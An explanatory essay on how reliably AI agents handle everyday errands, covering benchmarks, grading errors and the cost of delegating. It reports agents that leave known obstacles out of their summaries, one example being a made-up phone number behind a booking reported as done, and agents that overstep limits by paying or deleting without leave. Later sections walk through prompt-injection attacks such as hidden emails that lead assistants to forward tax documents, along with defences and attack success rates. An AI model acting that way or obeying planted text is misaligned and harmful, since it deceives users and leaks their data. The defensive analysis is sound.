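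METR's tasks also differ from real work. By METR's own account, a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. Witkin quotes this list in *Against the METR graph* and concludes that the horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, since OpenAI's agents also improved on the company's internal work, from 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue more narrowly that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can do.

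The lack of punishment for mistakes in tests matters most for errands. An agent that buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day may notice the mistake on the next screen but be unable to fix it.

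## Doing the same task correctly every time

One successful run shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it will succeed. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time can both book the right dentist appointment on the first try, and a user who has seen only that run can't tell them apart.

### Eight attempts at customer service

The measure pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed, comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents for an imaginary online shop and an imaginary airline. A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. In one script, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change the company's records. Afterwards a program checks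 whether the records match the one correct outcome and whether the customer received the right information. Every repetition of a task uses the same records and script, but the customer's wording varies, as it would in real life.

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but it completed only about 25% of them in all eight of eight attempts. The second figure is more worrying for a shop, because it can't simply discard the wrong refunds.

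Researchers can estimate pass^k from more than k attempts at a task. If an agent makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For example, if an agent succeeds on four of five attempts, there are ten possible groups of three attempts, and four of those groups contain only successes, so its estimated pass^3 on that task is 40%. Its estimated pass@3 is 100%, because every group of three includes at least one success.

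If all the shop's tasks had been equally hard for GPT-4o and its attempts independent, it would have passed all eight attempts at a task only about 2% of the time (0.61^8). The real figure was more than ten times higher, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, reports it on both τ-bench and a newer version with more varied customers.

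### ShellBench

ShellBench applies the same idea to personal errands. Koc and colleagues started with about 10.5 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share. Software grouped similar requests, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers then turned scenarios into 100 tasks and invented files for each one (a median of 188), including out-of-date notices and sometimes phishing emails. The tasks therefore represent real types of request with made-up details. Reviewers considered difficulty when choosing the tasks, so the scores don't show how often agents would fail at the original requests.

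Twelve models tried each task in five harnesses. In each harness, they made three attempts at each of three settings for how much the model reasons. One model didn't run in one harness, which leaves 53,100 attempts. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion, typically seven or eight. The table shows some of the results, averaged over harnesses and settings.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Runs that failed a safety criterion | Estimated cost per attempt |
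|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% | $0.46 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 14.4% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% | $0.01 |

The top three models succeed at almost the same rate but differ widely in cost. A hundred attempts with Astra would cost about $91 more than a hundred with GPT-6.1 Sol and produce about one more pass. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest improved the top three models' results by only 2.9 to 4.2 percentage points, and Gemini 4 Carbon did worse with more reasoning.

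### What one result predicts about the next

Astra's pass@3 was 75.1%. From this and the other two figures, we can work out how many of its three attempts succeeded on each task and compare that with an imaginary agent that has a 62.5% chance of succeeding on every attempt at every task.

| Successes in three attempts | Equal, independent chances | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |
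| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Astra's failures cluster in particular tasks, as GPT-4o's did, so the result of one attempt helps predict the next. The same figures imply that Astra's next attempt at the same task succeeds about 86% of the time after one success, but only about 23% of the time after one failure. A user who sees the agent fail would therefore probably do better to change the request or do the job by hand than to type the same request again.

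An 86% chance is still not very high for an agent that books appointments every week, and it probably overstates the agent's reliability. ShellBench repeats exactly the same request with the same files, whereas a real calendar changes from week to week.

The choice of harness hardly affected average scores across all the models, but it noticeably affected Astra's consistency. On single attempts, Astra scored 64.7% in Codex and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9 points. When it had to succeed on all three attempts (pass^3), it scored 54.7% and 37.7%, a gap of 17 points. Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better on single attempts in Claude Code than in a harness called Pi, but slightly worse on all three, though differences that small could be luck. Even so, pass^3 is the first score to check when choosing a harness for unattended work.

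### Safety failures on everyday tasks

Across all the runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion. Among runs that were otherwise correct, about one in ten failed at least one, with rates of 6.5% for Astra and 13.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini's pass rate is fairly close to the leaders', so a buyer who looked only at pass rates would miss this difference.

The failures vary a lot in seriousness. On a task about freight charges, 40.3% of the submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could cost the user money. In the tasks chosen for publication, the criterion agents failed most often required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered. They failed it 79.5% of the time, but that includes answers that never mentioned the pickup. Koc and colleagues judge that an answer would fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in these tasks just by not mentioning the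 relevant issue. The 15.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent does harm. Some omissions still matter, since a plan that forgets the pickup could leave a child waiting at school.

### How far to trust the grades

GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the models tested. It finished third, 1.1 points behind the leader, so even a small bias toward its own style of answer could change the top rankings.

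The judge also makes mistakes. When people graded a sample of the same criteria without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. One wrong fail is enough to fail a good run, though a wrong pass can also cause a bad run to pass. Nobody graded whole submissions by hand, so it isn't clear whether the published scores are too high or too low. On safety, people agreed with only 10 of the judge's 17 fails. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the safety failure rates may be too high.

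In a separate check, the judge graded the same 40 submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Some of the inconsistency that ShellBench attributes to agents therefore comes from the judge. Astra's true pass^3 is probably somewhat higher than 48.8%, and its true pass@3 somewhat lower than 75.1%.

Another possible source of bias is that Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. If there was any favouritism, it had little effect. OpenClaw came first on average by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and the paper reports that it drops to fourth under different grading rules.

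The grading rules are debatable. In the restaurant task, most attempts failed only because they didn't name the files behind their choice. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened on eight of nine attempts in Codex but on one of nine in OpenClaw.

The strict grade is a little fairer than it seems, because the user had asked for "the exact files". Without the criteria about naming sources, Astra's pass@1 rises from 62.5% to 70.5%, so about a fifth of its failures were due to those criteria alone. Koc and colleagues also tried removing the criteria about outdated information, which raises Astra's pass@1 to 74.7%. That change is harder to defend, because a user who relies on an old web page may go to a restaurant that has closed.

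### Reliability apart from ability

An agent can score badly on pass^k because it is inconsistent or because it is bad at the tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to separate these two causes in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures.

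The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. The other was 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors such as wrong answer keys. Each agent did every task five times, and then again with reworded requests, with tools that failed at random and with data in unfamiliar formats.

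| Dimension | What it covers | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, steps and cost | Same results on repeated runs are far from assured, even for the newest models |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool failures, new data formats and rewording | Most models cope with technical faults, but many are thrown by rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success | Better on average, but with little progress on GAIA in telling successes from failures |
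| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

Their main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

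This warning is useful, but it's easy to read too much into it. The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and the final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that passes every task on four attempts out of five scores 0.36, while one that always passes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. Both succeed 80% of the time, but the second agent's higher score seems fair because a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

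But an agent that fails every task on every attempt also scores 1. If its successor passes four attempts out of five, the score falls to 0.36, even though the new agent is more useful. Agents can therefore improve quickly on pass^k while improving slowly on this measure. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem, but part of the reason may be that some smaller models fail more consistently.

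They also consider the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models get better. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but reply that today's models are far from that. ShellBench gives the objection a little support. Astra, the most capable model, had mixed results on 26% of tasks, compared with 33% for the average combination of model and harness.

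### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a much simpler test of consistency on November 24, 2026. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it has 544 elementary questions with text or images, covering 20 basic abilities. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The test is meant to find out whether a model answers these questions and slight variations of them correctly every time.

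Google says that leading models have made significant progress on the exam in the past six months, but its announcement gives no scores. The exam doesn't involve using tools or changing anything in the world, and LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), an Italian report on the launch, cautions that a result on it isn't a complete assessment of reliability. The exam is relevant to agents because they have to read many small things correctly, and an agent that occasionally misreads a sign may also occasionally misread the date on a booking page.

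Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. That should keep the exam difficult, but scores on such questions will become an increasingly poor measure of how often models fail at everyday questions in general.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much it does alone. Success on nine tasks in ten may be fine for an assistant whose work somebody reviews, but not for a system that acts without supervision and fails unpredictably.

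Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes. They give it to an agent that succeeds 62.5% of the time, as Astra did on ShellBench, and spend ten minutes checking the result. If the agent has failed, they do the whole task themselves. The expected time is 10 + 0.375 × 30, or about 21 minutes, so delegating saves about 9 minutes. The task and checking times are assumptions, and the calculation ignores the cost of the agent and the time spent writing the request.

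In general, delegating a task saves pT − c, where p is the agent's success rate, T is the time the task takes by hand and c is the time needed to check the result. Here, delegation saves time if the agent succeeds in more than a third of attempts. Several models on ShellBench already meet this standard.

The calculation assumes that the person notices every failure. Suppose one failure in ten goes unnoticed and takes ten hours to fix, perhaps because the agent paid a wrong invoice and the person has to get the money back. Such failures happen on only 3.75% of tasks but add an average of 22.5 minutes to every task. The expected time rises to about 43 minutes, so delegating a task now takes about 13 minutes longer than doing it oneself. To break even at the same success rate, the person would have to catch about 96% of the failures.

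The table compares this agent with some others under the same assumptions. The last agent always reports its failures and never raises a false alarm, so the user doesn't need to check its work.

| Success rate | Time spent checking | Failures that go unnoticed | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 10 minutes | None | 9 minutes |
| 62.5% | 10 minutes | One in ten | −13 minutes |
| 80% | 10 minutes | One in ten | 3 minutes |
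| 95% | 10 minutes | One in ten | 16 minutes |
| 62.5%, reports every failure | None | None | 19 minutes |

The agent that fails on more than a third of its tasks but always reports its failures saves more time than the one that succeeds on 95%. No real agent reports its failures that reliably, and the result depends heavily on the assumed ten hours. For a dinner recommendation, the worst outcome might be an annoying walk to another restaurant, so a higher success rate would matter more. But when mistakes have serious consequences, a user can gain more from an agent that reliably reports its failures than from one that fails less often.

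If the user stops checking the work and relies entirely on the agent's own reports, an agent with a 62.5% success rate has to report at least 91% of its failures for delegation to break even. It also has to avoid false alarms, because an agent that reported failure every time would meet that threshold but be useless.

Users could also save time by checking faster, which is a good reason for the agent to name its sources. A restaurant recommendation that cites the booking confirmation takes a minute to verify, but without a source, the user might have to search 180 files. Cutting the checking time from ten minutes to two would save eight more minutes per task, as much as raising Astra's success rate from 62.5% to 89%.

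Asking the agent to try again after a failure is less promising. Astra's second attempt has only about a 23% chance of success, so it saves the user about 7 minutes of work on average. Checking it takes another ten minutes, so the user loses about 3 minutes by asking. A second attempt would be worthwhile if it had the usual 62.5% chance of success, because it would then save about 19 minutes on average.

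### Whether agents know when they have failed

Rabanser and colleagues measured this by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was in the result. They checked calibration, which is whether the confidence matches the success rate, so that an agent that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. They also checked discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

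An agent can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between its successes and failures. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user has no idea which tasks to check. The user in the break-even case needs discrimination, which has improved less than calibration. Newer models discriminated better on the airline tasks, but there was no noticeable improvement on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse. This may be because GAIA's tasks are more open-ended. If so, agents would probably have the same problem with errands, since many of those are open-ended too.

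Besides confidence scores, users have the agent's summary of what it did. Most people will read that summary, and the latest evidence on these summaries is discouraging. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on those two models, which are newer than GPT-6 Astra. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. For example, if the clinic's website rejected the user's phone number and the agent entered a made-up one, the summary might say only that the appointment is booked. The user would have no reason to check the number, and would find out only if the clinic tried to call.

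## Why hostile text can misdirect an agent

Suppose someone has added a line to the clinic's website that asks AI agents for the user's private details. The agent reads it along with the opening hours. If it complies, it has followed the wrong person's instructions, even though the browser, the website and the calendar all worked as designed.

Misdirecting an agent with hostile text is called prompt injection, a term that Simon Willison and others came up with in 2022. The user is the victim of prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules.

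### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens. When an agent opens a booking page, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the user's calendar and the text of the page. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they tend to do so whoever wrote them, a tendency Willison describes as gullibility.

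Developers can have the harness label a web page as coming from a tool, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft technique called spotlighting that sets untrusted material apart. But these labels are just more tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only learned to pay attention to them. By contrast, an operating system refuses to open a file for a user who lacks permission, no matter how persuasive the request is.

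Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Websites used to insert visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command of their own and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models, which receive instructions and other text through the same input.

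Developers also can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a page or file, because users often want it to follow them. A form may require dates in a certain order, and a software project usually comes with setup notes. Willison gives the example of a software package whose setup notes include an instruction to run a second program, which steals data. An agent that follows the notes is doing what the programmer asked. The agent therefore has to work out which instructions its user would want it to follow, and it can get this wrong.

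### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

An email assistant has all three: the inbox holds private data, anyone can put text into it by sending an email, and the assistant can send email itself. Suppose the user asks for a summary of unread messages, and in one of them a stranger asks the assistant to forward the user's tax documents. If the assistant complies, the stranger gets the documents without needing a password or a flaw in the software.

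If any one of the three is missing, this theft fails. An assistant with no private data has nothing to leak. One that can't send anything might still write a misleading summary, but the documents stay where they are. One that reads only messages from the user's colleagues is much safer, as long as nobody has taken over a colleague's account.

The trifecta is about stolen data, but prompt injection can do other damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to write an out-of-office reply. A hostile email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead, though the attacker learned nothing private. An agent that can delete files or spend money could do serious harm even if it had no way to send data to the attacker.

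Users can assemble the trifecta without noticing, by adding tools from different developers to the same agent. Some of those tools are themselves hostile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a study by Ox Security, a company that sells security software, which examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 44% contained instructions to send data out. That percentage covers only the flagged skills, so the study doesn't show how common hostile skills are overall.

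An agent with long-term memory may also store the hostile text and act on it weeks later. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, security researchers have demonstrated this, but attackers don't yet use it widely.

### How often attacks succeed

In AgentDojo, an early test of prompt injection from 2024, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 97 tasks with imitation email, banking, travel and chat tools, and planted hostile instructions in the data that the tools returned. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and a separate detector cut this to 8%. The researchers had written the attacks in advance, so the 8% applies only to attackers who hadn't tried to get around the detector.

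Since then, developers have moved towards testing with attackers that adapt, using how one attempt failed to change the next. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

In November 2025, Anthropic published results from testing prompt injection attacks on browser agents. The attacks came from a program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The safeguards from the first release of Anthropic's browser extension lowered the rate only to 7.6%, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

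The Opus 5 card reports a newer browser test with attacks by professional testers, covering 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. The safeguards in the last column are auto mode, which checks both the incoming text and the outgoing actions. All the figures are for models that reason before they act.

| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
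|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Opus 4.8 did far worse than the older Opus 4.5 did in November, most likely because the new attacks are stronger. The two sets of figures therefore shouldn't be compared directly. In the table, Mythos 5 also did much worse than the smaller Sonnet 5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to trick.

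The zeros are impressive, but the true rate could still be above zero. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.2%. Attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, though, and judged by the 129 scenarios, the share of such scenarios that an attacker could break might be as high as 2%. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't state whether the testers reworked their attacks to beat auto mode. Ten attempts per scenario would have given them little chance to do so.

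Anthropic tested agents that work through the screen against an attacker that had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had done much worse in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of its screen-based scenarios, and in 57.1% with safeguards on. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so both tests probably had 14 scenarios, though the attacker may have changed.

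Anthropic says these conditions favour the attacker, because real attackers don't know exactly how the agent is set up and risk being caught with every attempt. That is true of an attack on one company's private system, but anyone can subscribe to a consumer agent and practise on their own account until an attack works.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material from third parties, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra had already been trained against this kind of attacker.

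Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's own test overstates how well its models resist prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists attack success rates on that test of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for the smaller Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Anthropic's card reports the opposite order on a test from the security company Gray Swan, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

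Gray Swan's test uses attacks that people devised in a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. The attackers could adapt during the competition, but the test replays their attacks unchanged. With 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. These figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran the test differently. OpenAI used a larger set of attacks, which seems to be harder, since the success rate against Sol was 27.0% on that set and 20.0% on the smaller one. But OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, which should have lowered the success rate, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. The larger set raised the rate against Sol by only about a third, so it probably doesn't explain why the rate against Astra was about four times the rate against Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore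 probably more robust than Astra.

Newer Claude models have roughly kept up this level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model's results as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, did worse than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, and that most of its remaining weakness was in tasks it did through the screen.

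People who put together their own agents can't assume this level of protection. *SafeClawBench* (2026) ran 436 attack tasks against OpenClaw and two related systems. In the worst case, 69% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, while about 20% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on every system. Malicious plugins succeeded every time, with every model.

### Why 1% can be too high

If a hostile page has a 1% chance of misdirecting an agent, the chance that at least one of 100 such pages misdirects it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% per page, that chance falls to about 10%.

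The calculation assumes that the pages are independent, but repeated attacks on the same agent aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for that model as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Evidently some attacks worked easily, while others had almost no chance however often the attacker repeated them. Opus 5's browser results show the same pattern, since its 3.70% came from only 11 scenarios, in which more than 40% of attempts succeeded.

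A defense that stops 99% of hostile pages can still leave users at high risk. Suppose that one hostile page in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. A user whose agent meets 100 randomly chosen hostile pages has a 63% chance of at least one successful attack. Attackers, however, don't choose at random. Once someone finds the page that always works, they can copy it, and the average success rate over all attacks becomes a poor measure of the danger. This is the strongest reason for Willison's remark that 99% is "a failing grade" in application security.

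Most web pages aren't hostile. Suppose an agent reads 100 pages a day, one page in 10,000 is hostile, and each hostile page succeeds 1% of the time. The user then has about a 3.6% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. Many people might accept that risk for an agent that can't do much damage. But across a million users, the same assumptions give about 36,500 successful attacks a year. The share of hostile pages is a guess, and it would probably rise if attacks became profitable.

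### Training and filtering

Training is the defence that disrupts users' work least, because a well-trained model can ignore hostile text and carry on with the task. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build an automated attacker for Atlas. The attacker proposes an attack, uses a simulator to see how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and revises the attack before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked. The attacker found ways to get the agent to carry out harmful tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies that OpenAI's human testers hadn't found.

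In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks can consist mostly of one attack in different words, so the model learns to recognise that attack rather than the general problem. Training also can't prove that no attack will still work.

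Classifiers are separate models that look for attacks. One kind inspects text before the agent acts on it, and another inspects the agent's actions before the harness carries them out. Anthropic's auto mode uses both kinds, so an attack has to get past two checks. In Anthropic's coding test, adding only the check on incoming text reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%.

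Classifiers can raise false alarms, blocking legitimate actions as well as attacks. A filter that blocked every web page would stop every attack hidden in one, but the agent couldn't do its work. Auto mode is surely far less disruptive, or programmers wouldn't tolerate it. But Anthropic's browser results don't include how many legitimate actions it blocked, which we would need, along with how many attacks it stopped, to compare it fairly with other classifiers.

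Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes two of the results that Anthropic published in support. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. In a separate study, auto mode would have blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. The two results are compatible because the second study began with the dangerous command already waiting for approval, so the model had no chance to resist the attack earlier. An attacker who got past the model would presumably have a chance of success closer to 11% than to zero.

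### Keeping the planner away from hostile text

Another approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, and to limit what that model can do. In 2023 Willison proposed a design with two models. One plans the work and calls the tools. The other, which has no tools, reads all untrusted text so that the planner never sees it. The harness handles the second model's results without showing them to the planner, which might refer to a summary as "item 1" and ask the harness to display it.

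Separating the planner from the model that reads emails prevents a hostile email from adding a step to the plan, but the email can still change the details. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Priya the document she mentioned in her last email. The planner correctly decides to find the email, identify the document and send it. If an attacker has tampered with the email, the reading model may name the wrong document. It may also supply the wrong address if the plan takes the address from the email.

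In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a system designed to close this gap. The planner writes a short program from the user's request alone. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks these records against a set of rules written in ordinary code, which hostile text can't override. A rule might allow the agent to send a document only to people who already have access to it. If an untrusted email supplies the address of someone without access, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

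On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for a system without it. The drop is small, but AgentDojo's tools have fixed commands, so a planner can write the whole program in advance. Booking a dentist appointment through an unfamiliar website is harder, because the planner can't know which buttons the untrusted page has until some model looks at it. The planner loses its protection if it reads the page itself, but otherwise the model that does read it has to choose the clicks, and a hostile page can influence them.

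Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules, and users will learn to agree without reading if the agent asks for permission too often. Nor does CaMeL protect against false information. A hostile review can still convince the reading model that a bad hotel is excellent, and no rule about data will prevent this. Willison was enthusiastic about such designs when he discussed the trifecta, but noted that they help only developers who build an application from the start, not users who combine tools themselves.

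### Removing one of the three elements

The simplest protection is to remove part of the trifecta. An agent that browses while logged out has little private data to leak, and OpenAI recommends this for tasks that don't need an account. Logged-out browsing works well for comparing hotel prices but not for checking a calendar. Limiting the agent to trusted text is also effective, but it rules out most of the web and most email.

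Willison considers an agent's ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove, because an agent can often do useful work without sending anything to strangers. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ordinary ChatGPT accounts its Lockdown Mode, which uses fixed rules rather than a model's judgement to limit network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that hostile text can still make an answer wrong. Dane Stuckey, its head of security, recommended the mode for people at higher risk but not for everyone, because it disables some functions.

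A shopping agent can't work under such a restriction, since it has to send an address and payment details to a shop. Many other errands also require sending private data to an outside website.

Fixed rules can also have holes. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only certain addresses, to stop attackers from using an address to carry data out. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found an exception in those rules and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception. Six months earlier, another company had extracted files from Claude Cowork through a permitted connection to Anthropic's own servers. Such holes are easier to deal with than a model's tendency to follow hostile text, because once a developer closes one, that route stays closed. But developers have to think of every route, and almost any tool that contacts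 the internet provides one.

### Is the remaining risk tolerable?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it with scams and the manipulation of people online. It expects attackers to keep adapting, and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Willison agrees that nobody knows how to prevent these attacks completely, but he thinks people should avoid the trifecta altogether, because an attacker will look for whatever the defences miss.

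By the summer of 2026, some people thought this view was too pessimistic. No browser-based prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, though this applies only in Anthropic's own software with auto mode on. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*, on that result. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have titled its August post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

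*The Economist* made a more general case for tolerating some risk in September 2025. It compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built bridges much stronger than necessary. Willison replied that this doesn't work for security, because attackers deliberately look for weak points. He is right about a single defence with a known weakness. But several different defences can still help, because the check on the model's actions may stop an attack that fools the model, and an attack that passes both may do little harm if the agent has no access to anything valuable. If the three defences failed independently, each 10% of the time, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. Attackers will look for attacks that beat all three, so the real figure would be higher, but probably still much lower than 10%.

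Fraud and phishing are a better comparison than bridges, because they also involve attackers. Banks tolerate some card fraud, and firms let employees read email even though some of them will fall for a scam. On this view, an agent only has to be harder to fool than the person it replaces, and it would be unreasonable to require a perfect defence.

The comparison between agents and employees who fall for scams has two weaknesses. First, millions of people may use the same model, so an attack that works on one agent will probably work on most of them, whereas employees differ, and a scam that works on one will fail on many others. The developer can also fix all the agents at once, which no employer can do with its staff, but only after noticing the attack. Second, banks tolerate fraud because they can usually reverse the payment or absorb the loss, but nobody can undo the leak of a user's medical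 records.

This suggests that the risk is already tolerable for some uses of the best-protected agents, such as comparing products while logged out or buying things with a low-limit card. The risk is much harder to justify for an agent with access to a whole inbox, where a single successful attack could expose password resets and years of private correspondence. OpenAI likewise advises users to limit logins and avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to deal with all their email.

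Banks also know roughly how much fraud costs them, because customers report it and somebody has to pay. Developers publish how often attacks succeed in tests, but not against real users. In September 2025, Willison observed that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection. The absence of large thefts is encouraging, but agents can also leak data, and many victims may never find out.

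## When agents do more than they were asked, and the safeguards against it

Overreach is when an agent, without being tricked, does something the user didn't ask for or allow. In the dentist errand, the agent could cancel the wrong meeting or pay for something the user didn't want, even if none of the pages or emails it read were deceptive.

An agent can cause harm without an attacker in at least four ways. It can misread the request, such as by clearing all of Tuesday when the user only wanted an hour for the dentist. It can be wrong about the state of a file or account, for instance if the calendar failed to load and looked empty. It can take a shortcut, such as deleting a colleague's meeting to free the slot. Or it can break a limit that it mentioned in its own reasoning, such as by paying a deposit after the user ruled out any payment. These errors may have the same result for the user,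 but they need different remedies. For example, clearer wording helps prevent a misreading but not an error caused by a calendar that didn't load.

### Misread requests and mistaken beliefs

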